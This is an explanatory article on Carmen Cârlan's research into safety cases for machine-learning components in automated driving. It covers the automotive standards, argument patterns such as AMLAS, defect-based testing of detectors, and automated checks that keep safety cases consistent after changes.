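# Carmen Cârlan's research on safety assurance of machine learning in automated driving

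## What the automotive safety standards ask of a learned component

Carmen Cârlan is a safety engineer who studies how to argue, with evidence, that a complex system is safe enough to use. She was on the scientific staff of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, from 2015 to 2022, according to her career profile on The Org, *Carmen Carlan*. While there, she was also a doctoral student of Alexander Pretschner at the Technical University of Munich, according to her web page. Her dissertation topic was building and maintaining model-based safety cases, and The Org still lists the doctorate as in progress. She then joined Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh. She was a system safety engineer and Director of Safety Products there as of 2024, according to the latest dated record of her post, The SCSC Newsletter's *60 Seconds with … Carmen Carlan*.

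Her work on cars deals with components that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. At fortiss she worked on a project about such a detector. Her account, *Experience in software and system engineering research and teaching*, lists hazard identification, safety requirements for the learned component and the system-level safety argument among her tasks. Four documents guide this kind of work. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even when nothing in them is broken. UL 4600 covers the safety argument for a self-driving vehicle as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800, the newest, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

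### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, add that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Test reports alone don't meet this standard, because a reader must also be able to see why they show that the system is safe. For an automated vehicle, the environment is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

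Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language with a small vocabulary. Goals are claims, strategies are reasoning steps, and solutions are items of evidence. Context and assumptions fix the terms on which the claims hold. Version 3 of the notation's community standard, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites, dates from 2021. An invented argument for a pedestrian detector could look like this:

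- Goal 1: The detector is safe enough to trigger emergency braking within the ODD.
- Context: The ODD is city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and at dusk, without snow.
- Assumption: The brakes stop the car within their specified distance once the signal arrives.
- Strategy: Argue over each way in which the detector could contribute to hitting a pedestrian.
- Goal 2: The detector recognises pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. Solution: results on test images that nobody used in training, and track tests with dummies.
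- Goal 3: The test images represent the ODD. Solution: a report counting the images by lighting, weather, clothing and posture.
- Goal 4: The on-board computer runs the detector correctly or signals a fault. Solution: results of tests in which engineers deliberately cause faults.

Goal 1 holds if goals 2 to 4 hold and the strategy has left nothing out. Goal 3 deserves the closest look, because if the test images contain hardly any dusk scenes, the numbers under goal 2 apply to an easier ODD. A reviewer who doubts the case can challenge goal 3 specifically. Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues published a reusable pattern for arguments of this kind in 2020 (listed in fortiss' *Scientific publications*).

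### ISO 26262: when something malfunctions

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. It covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software.

The work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and in which driving situations, then rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classes. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to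 C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which expresses how rigorously the developers must guard against the hazard. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but for events rated at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of ten means ASIL D, the strictest level, nine means C, eight means B and seven means A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough.

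Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street. The injuries may be fatal (S3) and the situation is common (E4). If nobody in the car is watching the road, the event is uncontrollable (C3), so the sum is ten and the level is D. If an attentive driver would normally manage to brake (C2), the level is C. Automating the driving can therefore raise the level even if the detector stays the same.

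Next, the engineers write a safety goal for each hazard, here something like "the car shall brake for pedestrians in its path". The goal carries the ASIL of its hazard, and every requirement derived from it inherits that level. Engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on particular hardware and software. They verify that each stage correctly refines the one above, and they test the finished pieces, from single software units up to the complete system. Each step produces documents, such as a hazard list, a requirements list or a test report, which the standard calls work products. *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan's poster for the German research project CrESt, explains that the safety case compiles its evidence from these work products and has to stay consistent with them when the design changes.

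For software, the scheme is based on what Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call the safety assurance principle, which holds that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Developers have to show that they specified, reviewed and tested the code with the care required for its ASIL, but they do not have to measure how often it makes errors.

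### Why a trained network fits ISO 26262 badly

A pedestrian detector undermines that principle in two ways. First, nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is nearly always a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair half hidden by a van is one too. Second, the training images do not replace a specification, which covers every possible input, because they are a finite sample that may leave out the rare and dangerous cases.

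Reviewers also cannot inspect a neural network line by line for faulty logic, as they can with hand-written code, because the network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights.

Salay and Czarnecki, two researchers at the University of Waterloo, put numbers on the damage. They assessed the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which called for 83 methods ranging from coding guidelines to test-coverage metrics. For each verification and testing method they judged whether it would still work if one of the two properties were missing. They then computed a weighted share for each ASIL a:

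S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m,a) is 1 for a method that the standard recommends at that level and 2 for one that it highly recommends. Averaged over the four levels, the shares were:

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable model | 50% | 52% |
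| Specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A deep network for detecting pedestrians has both problems at once, a case the two researchers did not score. A method would have to work despite both, so the usable share can be at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These figures reflect two people's judgement about which methods apply, and don't measure how often any detector fails. They still show that engineers can run a network on test cases but lose most of the reviewing and a firm basis for choosing those cases.

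Salay and Czarnecki's remedies began with a decision gate, under which engineers should program any requirement they can specify completely instead of using machine learning. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes that test, because ordinary sensors and signal processing can do it. For requirements that fail it, such as "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", they replaced the full specification with two documents. The first holds the strongest partial specification available, for example that moving a pedestrian sideways in the image must not change the detector's answer: F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the detector, I an image and g the shift. The second states requirements on the data for training and testing.

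The assessment is partly out of date, since a new edition of ISO 26262 came out a few months after it. But the gap remained, and in 2024 ISO included an annex in ISO/PAS 8800 analyzing where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning.

### ISO 21448: when nothing is broken

A detector can also work as designed, on hardware without faults, and still miss a person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that falls short without having a fault. The shortfall may be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers did not specify what the car should do in some situation, or a performance insufficiency, where the specification is right but the sensors or algorithms cannot meet it. The standard's introduction specifically mentions machine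 learning as an area where these insufficiencies matter.

An insufficiency can cause no hazardous behaviour for years, until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road such as low sun. Much of the work under ISO 21448 therefore consists of searching for weaknesses in the function together with the circumstances that expose them. Once engineers have found such a combination, they can improve the system, restrict the function (for example, by preventing its use at dusk), or have the system hand control back to the driver.

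The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to address because a team can reproduce them and measure the response. For unknown ones, the team can only drive, simulate and search until it has grounds to believe that few remain. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give an example acceptance target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If such events occur independently at a constant rate of exactly one per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none in N kilometres is e^(−N/1,000,000). Getting that chance below 5% takes about three million kilometres without an event, all driven with the same software and on roads representative of the ODD.

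ISO 21448 also differs from ISO 26262 in how it selects hazards for further analysis. It leaves out exposure and requires a further look at a potential hazard's residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road alongside the motorway, but it wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the feature. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These ratings add up to six, which gives QM, so ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures for the function. Under ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 ratings oblige the team to assess the remaining risk. The paper assumes rather than measures that this risk is too high, so the example only illustrates the procedure, but it does show that a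 learned component rated QM can still need safety work.

### One missed pedestrian

When a car's detector fails to report a woman stepping into the road at dusk, and the car does not brake as a result, the safety standard that applies depends on why the detector failed.

| Why the detector missed her | Document |
|---|---|
| The camera's image sensor has failed and half the picture is blank | ISO 26262 |
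| A programming error discards detections while the car is turning | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun washes out the picture and the detector's confidence drops below its threshold | ISO 21448 |
| She uses a wheelchair, and the specification covered only people on foot | ISO 21448 |
| The training images contained almost nobody in dark clothes at dusk | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| An attacker tampered with the images | None of these; cybersecurity has its own standards |

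An observer on the pavement could not tell the six causes apart. The causes can also combine. For example, low sun may cause the detector to fail because the training images included too few examples of it. A manufacturer that has met every requirement of ISO 26262 has dealt with sensor failures and programming errors, but may still not know how low sun affects the detector.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

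UL 4600, first published in 2020, gives guidance on what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover when there is no human driver to fall back on. The Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's speaker profile, *Philip Koopman*, credits the Carnegie Mellon University engineer with originating the standard. UL 4600 prescribes no single development method and sets no numerical pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are metrics that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. Wagner and Cârlan write that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 appeared, but they have an interest in this view because their employer sells a safety case framework.

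ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the learned component itself. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month earlier, found that AI safety standards for cars lagged behind general AI standards on data dependence and the system's whole life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 has long clauses on both. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover an AI system's malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. Which of those two standards a team also needs depends on the function. For a network that estimates the charge of a car battery, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the function has no complex sensors. A camera-based detector also needs ISO 21448.

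In outline, a team developing a pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800 starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned to the detector. It defines the range of inputs the detector must handle and derives more specific requirements on its behaviour. The team must link each of these to requirements on the data, and back again, so that a requirement to work at dusk leads to a requirement for dusk images. It checks the datasets, tests the detector alone and then within the larger system, and analyses the causes of errors. After release, it monitors the detector in the field, periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument and approves any retrained version afresh. This argument is specific to the project and connects all these activities. ISO says it relies on such an argument because AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would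 fit every case.

That leaves the manufacturer to choose the numbers, which is difficult. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for a module that determines whether the car is inside its ODD. The module must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It computes a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 errors rather than one, although each requirement looks sensible on its own.

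*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) traces the difficulty to the structure of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that those two standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 systems, in which the car drives and the human takes over on request. This seems the most serious of the criticisms, because without the breakdown a safety case can show that a detector meets its target but leave open whether the target was right. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) works through a GSN argument about delayed steering in a vehicle that contains a language model, and concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are still incomplete for such models.

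### Editions in force in late 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one, and ISO confirmed its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), after a review in 2024. A third edition is in preparation. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes. In January 2024 UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a 2027 release with updates for AI. Like the 2018 edition, the draft of Part 8 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but not how well a system performs when it works as intended, so the case of the pedestrian in low sun still falls under ISO 21448.

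ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. UL 4600 has been in its third edition since March 2023.

ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, from December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. The full standard is at an early stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a new 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) covers general requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning.

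## Arguing that a learned component meets its safety requirements

### The 2020 pattern

*A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) presents a pattern for arguing that an ML component correctly implements the safety requirements assigned to it. The pattern is intended to fill the gap that ISO 26262 leaves for machine learning. A safety case pattern is an argument template in which the claims and their order stay fixed, and engineers fill in the component, its requirements and its evidence for each project.

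Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, list four areas that the pattern covers. For a pedestrian detector, a team might fill them in as follows (the evidence is invented):

- Requirements: the team has correctly refined the component's safety requirements into ones that it can test. Evidence: a review of each refinement step.
- Data: the images suit those requirements. Evidence: a report counting the images by lighting, distance and posture.
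- Design: the network's structure suits the task. Evidence: a comparison of candidate networks for speed and accuracy.
- Training: the team trained the network properly. Evidence: training records, and results on images kept out of training.

The pattern has detailed subclaims for data, design and training, but not for requirements. This is a weakness because a mistake in the requirements affects everything that is checked against them. If the requirements leave out wheelchair users, a dataset without them passes the data check, and a network that cannot recognise them passes its tests.

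Wozniak and colleagues placed the pattern within a wider method for generating automotive safety cases and tried it on a pedestrian avoidance system. The notes to *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* link to a downloadable copy of the resulting safety case. The trial shows that engineers can apply the pattern to a realistic function. Finding out whether it helps them catch mistakes would require comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

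### The AI-Blueprint

Claims about data, design and training are hard to support if the team worked without a plan. In *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a fortiss white paper from October 2020, Putzer and Wozniak therefore proposed a development process for AI. They treat AI as a third kind of technology, alongside hardware and software. A reviewer can trace a software requirement to the code that meets it and back, but Putzer and Wozniak conclude that this is impossible for a neural network, because its requirements are only implicit in its training data.

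An AI-Blueprint is a template process for one type of AI. Each type needs its own because training a deep network on labelled images has little in common with building a symbolic planner, for example. But all blueprints share the same interfaces. The team receives requirements, each with a "trustworthiness performance level" that rates it on a single scale. It returns the finished component with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value for how trustworthy the chosen methods and measurements have made the component.

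In the example for neural networks, the team prepares the data, designs the network and trains it, then verifies the training, the design and the function before deployment. It keeps separate images for fitting the network, for steering the training and for the final tests. Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan (2021), in *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a process model of this kind, with methods and metrics for the different phases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give concrete examples of such metrics from an open-source toolkit:

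| Phase | Method or metric | What it tells the team |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Scenario coverage | Which combinations of ODD conditions the images lack |
| Learning and validation | Perturbation loss | How much performance drops when noise is added |
| Testing | Neuron activation coverage | Which combinations of learned features the test images never trigger |
| Operation | Runtime monitor | Whether a new image is unlike the known data |

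The confidence indicator is the least developed part of the scheme. The preprint *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) calls the indicator λ_AI and leaves its full definition to later papers. Without an agreed way to calculate it, two teams could assign different values to the same network.

### Four kinds of evidence

Measured failure rates are the most direct evidence. Sahu and Cârlan used a German collection of traffic sign images to test a network that recognises stop signs, and it missed 3.33% of the stop signs. That rate applies to similar images, but it may be quite different for others because small changes in the input can sharply change a network's output.

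A team can also test for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise or overconfidence. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images, the network missed 32.6% of the signs. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists, but a network that passes may still have other weaknesses.

Evidence about precautions taken during development, such as checks on the data, shows how careful the team was but rarely how much the precautions lowered the failure rate. For a second network, which marks railway track in images, Sahu and Carlan found that 712 of 714 pairs of ODD conditions (99.7%) appeared in the test images. But the list of conditions omitted fog. With artificial fog, the network's score for overlap between marked and correct areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The coverage figure also counts a pair as covered even if it appears in only one image.

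The last kind of evidence concerns safeguards that work while the car is driving. With a runtime monitor that filters out unfamiliar images, the stop sign network missed 7.9% of the signs in snow instead of 32.6%, but the 7.9% counts only images that the monitor let through. The safety case still needs an argument about what the car does when the monitor rejects an image with a stop sign in it. The monitor helped much less with images that the researchers had manipulated to make the network detect stop signs, where the false alarm rate fell only from 25.82% to about 22%.

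### A detector at a pedestrian crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) traced one requirement, that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, from the vehicle down to the data. The car's ODD is British roads in daylight and varying weather, and the researchers assumed that people cross only at the crossing.

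They derived the detector's requirements from this. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on it or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50 metres are meant to let a car stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by about 20 km/h each second. With a speed v of 16.7 m/s and a deceleration a of 5.56 m/s², the braking distance v²/2a is about 25 metres. The paper does not explain the other 25 metres. They would give the car 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h to detect the person and react before braking. That seems a sensible margin, but a safety case would have to state it.

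The researchers then wrote 14 requirements for the data, which has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They checked JAAD, a public collection of videos from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. The image resolution and camera position were acceptable, but the videos showed no British crossings, fog, sunsets, running pedestrians or people with disabilities. In most images the pedestrians were also very close to the car, although the requirement concerns a distance of 50 metres.

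The test results for a network trained on this data came next. They use the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false alarm rates, so a lower value is better.

| Pedestrian's height in the image (pixels) | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
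| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The top row matters most here because distant pedestrians look small. Its miss rate of 46.78% is more than twice the 20% of frames in which the requirement allows a miss. The comparison is rough because the miss rate is an average over several settings, while the requirement applies to sequences of frames, which Gauerhof and colleagues could not test.

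Even the table's top row may overstate the detector's performance. The car's camera takes images 1,280 pixels wide. If its field of view were 50 degrees (assumed here for illustration), an adult 1.70 metres tall would appear about 47 pixels tall at 50 metres, just below the smallest size in the table.

The detector also did better on small, fully visible pedestrians in snow, missing 39.30% of them. This result does not support a claim about snowy weather, because the videos showed snow on the ground but no falling snow.

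The remaining gap is therefore large, and this detector could not support a safety case. Gauerhof and colleagues expected a public dataset to fall short. With their method, a team can still identify which images to collect next. The method also partly addresses the concern about tracing, because a team can link a requirement to the data, though not to individual weights in the network.

### York's AMLAS method

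The crossing study used an early form of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define what the component does in the system and what the safety case has to cover.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the ML component.
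3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model on data that played no part in training.
6. Integrate it into the system and check the system's safety requirements again.

Each stage has its own argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. The team may have to return to earlier stages, for example to revise the requirements and gather more data if verification reveals conditions in which the model fails.

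AMLAS overlaps with the 2020 pattern, but it also has a scoping stage that ties the component to a particular vehicle and a final stage that tests the component inside that vehicle. Neither is among the four areas that Salay and colleagues list for the 2020 pattern. Paterson and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a road sign that applies only to cars leaving a motorway. A detector may read the sign correctly but misjudge its location, and the car may then stop abruptly on the main carriageway. Measuring how accurately the detector reads signs would not reveal that hazard.

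AMLAS also includes guidance on producing the evidence, which the fortiss researchers covered separately in the AI-Blueprint. A team starting from nothing would probably find AMLAS the more complete guide. The 2020 pattern is closer in style to the ISO 26262 safety cases that car makers already write.

### From test results to the road

All these arguments depend on test results, and the main objection to them is that the results may not hold for the whole ODD. Cârlan raises this objection herself, writing with Sahu that test data may be biased, unbalanced or unrepresentative and may contain few of the critical situations, so results on it inspire little confidence as safety evidence.

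Their reply is to look for failures on purpose. In defect-based software testing, a good test is one that is likely to expose a fault. Applied to a learned component, the process has four steps:

1. Choose a metric for the data and identify the defects it could expose.
2. Measure it, and add images if the result is below target.
3. Run the component on the new images. If its score drops, they have exposed a weakness.
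4. Repeat with another metric to look for other defects.

The snow and fog results came from this process. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that it can find only the weaknesses that the chosen metrics reveal, and they rely on runtime monitors for situations the tests miss. A test set full of difficult images also no longer has the same mix as ordinary traffic, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the road. A team would need a separate, representative set for that.

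Salay and colleagues object instead that even an accurate failure rate for a detector is not enough to predict how often the car will crash. They cite a safety case template with two sample claims, one that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and the other that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template doesn't explain how the second number affects the first.

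Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, supplies the missing steps. It starts from driving scenarios in which a mistake could cause a crash, then works out which sequences of perception errors would be dangerous in each. In simplified form:

P(crash) ≤ Σ P(scenario) × P(dangerous error | scenario) × P(crash | dangerous error, scenario)

The sum runs over all the identified scenarios. Suppose a car meets a crossing pedestrian every 10 kilometres, and half of all dangerous errors in that situation end in a collision. If the limit is one collision per 100 million kilometres, the car has ten million such encounters in that distance and may make two dangerous errors. The detector's target is therefore one dangerous error in five million encounters. (These numbers are invented.)

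This is a more useful target than a general accuracy score because it ignores harmless errors, such as missing a person far from the road. But showing by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a component meets it would take about 15 million independent encounters without a dangerous error. Salay and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the target into error rates for particular conditions and single frames, which a team can estimate with ordinary tests. The calculation still depends on the team having found all the dangerous scenarios, and a list of scenarios can have gaps, just as a dataset can.

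### SMIRK and the limits of synthetic data

Simulation can provide more test cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs entirely in a simulator, and published both the software and the complete safety case for its learned component. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside the York team. They deliberately kept the ODD minimal, but the safety case still became large, with AMLAS requiring 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

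The simulator let them test the braking as well as the detection. This is valuable because many safety problems do not show up when engineers test a model only on stored images.

But Borg and colleagues found that training on simulated data especially limits the validity of the negative examples, which teach the network what is not a pedestrian. This is probably because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, while a real street also has shop dummies, advertising posters and coats hanging on railings. A detector that never triggers braking for the wrong object in simulation might do so in a city. The published argument therefore supports the safety claim for SMIRK only in its simulator, and a team would need real images before making the same claim about a car.

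They also learned that the formula for choosing the best of several trained models involves safety decisions. It sets how many false alarms the team will accept to avoid one missed pedestrian, so the whole team has to agree on it.

Sahu and Cârlan faced a similar limit. They lacked the resources to collect new images, so they altered existing ones, and they leave open whether synthetic images can replace real ones in testing. In their most extreme test, they generated images to trigger every combination of learned features that the original test data had missed, and the network failed to recognise 98.33% of the stop signs. To draw conclusions about road safety from that figure, someone would first have to show that a camera could take such images.

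### Cars that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and written or spoken instructions and produces driving actions and explanations in words. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled data, such as image classifiers, and not for generative AI. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two patterns for systems that use VLA models. Engineers use one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. The patterns contain placeholders for each system's details, an idea for which Yu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Cârlan and Barbara Gallina.

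The main change is that the correct answer depends on the driving situation. While a pedestrian is either in the image or not, an instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park and deadly when a child is standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the argument among nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They also extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

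They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-only driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They say that SimLingo should accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without collecting too many penalty points, a reason that applies only in the simulator. A safety case for a real car would need a better reason, for example that ignoring a passenger's request to stop could be dangerous.

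People can also phrase instructions in endless ways, so the team can't list them all in advance as it might list weather conditions. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, along with cases where the inputs contradict each other.

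## Keeping the argument correct when the system or its environment changes

A safety case holds for one version of a vehicle in one ODD, but manufacturers keep changing both. They replace cameras, retrain networks and send cars to new cities. After such a change, ISO 26262 and UL 4600 call for engineers to do a change impact analysis, which identifies the affected claims and evidence, and then update the safety case. Neither standard explains how to do the analysis, as Cârlan, Gallina and Soima note in *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021), so safety engineers do it by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

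### Direct impact, propagated impact and false positives

The invented safety case for a pedestrian detector had four goals and an ODD that excluded snow. Suppose the manufacturer now wants the car to drive in snow.

The change directly affects goal 3, the claim that the test images represent the ODD, because none of the images shows snow. It also directly affects the assumption that the brakes stop the car within their specified distance. The impact then propagates upwards to goal 2, the claim that the detector recognises pedestrians early enough, because part of the evidence for goal 2 comes from the same images. From goal 2 it reaches goal 1, the claim that the detector is safe enough, which depends on goal 2.

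Goal 4 claims that the on-board computer runs the detector correctly or signals a fault. Snow in front of the camera doesn't affect that claim, but a tool that flags everything connected with the ODD would flag it anyway. An engineer would then have to spend time ruling out this false positive. Missing a claim that the change does undermine is more dangerous, because the safety case still looks complete.

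### The 2021 review

Cârlan and colleagues looked for every automated method published between 2000 and 2020 for keeping safety cases up to date. They started from papers they already knew, hand-searched the proceedings of major safety and software conferences, searched six databases and followed citations. Soima did the searching, Cârlan reviewed each selection and Gallina checked the extracted data. They found 65 papers describing 26 methods and rated each method on six criteria.

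| What the method does | Methods (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Finds only direct impacts | 15 |
| Also computes how impacts propagate | 8 |
| Regenerates the argument from templates instead | 3 |
| Measures impact quantitatively | 2 |
| Handles a changed assumption about the environment | 0 |

Five of the eight methods that compute propagation also produce false positives. One of the two quantitative methods uses hardware failure rates, which a neural network doesn't have. The other is meant to calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but its developers gave no details of the calculation.

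The zero in the last row matters most for learned components. When an assumption about the environment changes, as with snow, an engineer has to review every part of the argument that depends on it.

The reviewers also rated two of Cârlan's methods. The older one, built into the modelling tool AutoFOCUS3, computes propagation but produces false positives. The newer one, checkable safety cases, meets every criterion except quantitative assessment, and only two other methods score as well. Two of the three reviewers had helped to design it, so this rating deserves some caution. The criteria also don't cover missed impacts, so a method could score well by flagging very little.

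### Checkable safety cases

Cârlan presented checkable safety cases in her CrESt poster and, in more detail, in a 2020 paper with Petrișor, Gallina and Schoenhaar. In a checkable safety case, some boxes in the GSN diagram have a fixed type and a link to an item in another engineering model. A "hazard mitigation" goal, for instance, always links to one entry in the hazard list, while other types link to requirements or to parts of the system design. In an ordinary GSN diagram, a goal is just a sentence in a box, and software can't determine what the sentence is about.

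With these links, a tool can test the argument against the models. Suppose a strategy s argues over all the requirements in a list L. The argument is complete if

for every r in L there is a goal g such that s → g and link(g) = r

where s → g means that g supports the strategy. The same rule applies to hazards. When an engineer adds a hazard to the list, the tool warns that the argument has no goal about it. The poster lists adding a hazard among the changes tried on a safety case for a platoon of small rovers.

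The 2020 paper uses a system that drives a car through city intersections and then hands control back to the driver. One of its safety goals is to detect road users and the layout of the road, at ASIL D. The designers divided this task among lidar, radar and cameras, each with a lower ASIL. The paper defines seven consistency criteria, and the example shows warnings for five of them:

| Criterion | What has to hold | Change in the example that breaks it |
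|---|---|---|
| Reference existence | Every linked item still exists | Someone deletes the requirement to detect potholes and small objects |
| Argument completeness | The argument covers every hazard and requirement | A new requirement about short-range cameras has no goal |
| Trace correctness | Claims support each other in the same way as the requirements behind them | A new requirement does not derive from the safety goal above it |
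| Correct ASIL decomposition | The components' levels together satisfy the original level | A new requirement has an ASIL that breaks the rules for dividing it |
| Refinement correctness | The design still satisfies the requirement | "Medium range zone" becomes "long range zone", so the old verification result is out of date |
| ODD assumptions validity | The system is safe in the conditions now assumed | No example |
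| Up-to-date evidence | The evidence reflects the current system and its environment | No example |

These checks detect inconsistency but don't determine whether a change is safe. The engineers deleted the pothole requirement because detecting small objects made the system perform worse, and the tool reports a broken link. Deleting the matching goal removes the warning, even though the car is no longer required to look for potholes.

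The checks can also raise false alarms, despite the review's rating. Any edit to a requirement marks its verification result as outdated, so correcting a spelling mistake would trigger a new verification. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues leave identifying harmless edits to future work. In the review, Cârlan and her co-authors criticize other methods for the same weakness.

The checks run in FASTEN.Safe, part of an open-source environment for specifying and verifying critical systems. A company needs models of its hazards, requirements and design to use it. Many older projects have only text documents, often spread over tools that don't exchange data. The company may also have to show that the checking tool is reliable enough for safety work.

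The tool did not yet check the ODD automatically. The paper describes changes to the operating context as usually undesirable because they affect the entire argument. Avoiding such changes is reasonable for a conventional controller but hard for a learned detector, because testing keeps revealing new conditions that the ODD description should mention.

### Why model checking does not carry over to neural networks

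Checkable safety cases get much of their evidence from model checking. A model checker explores every state a design model can reach and reports whether any violates a formally stated requirement. After a design change, the tool can rerun the model checker and update the evidence.

Formal methods are hard to apply to a pedestrian detector because it has no complete specification to check against. Sahu and Cârlan also put the practical limit for these methods at networks of a few thousand neurons, whereas networks for safety-critical functions usually have millions of neurons and parameters.

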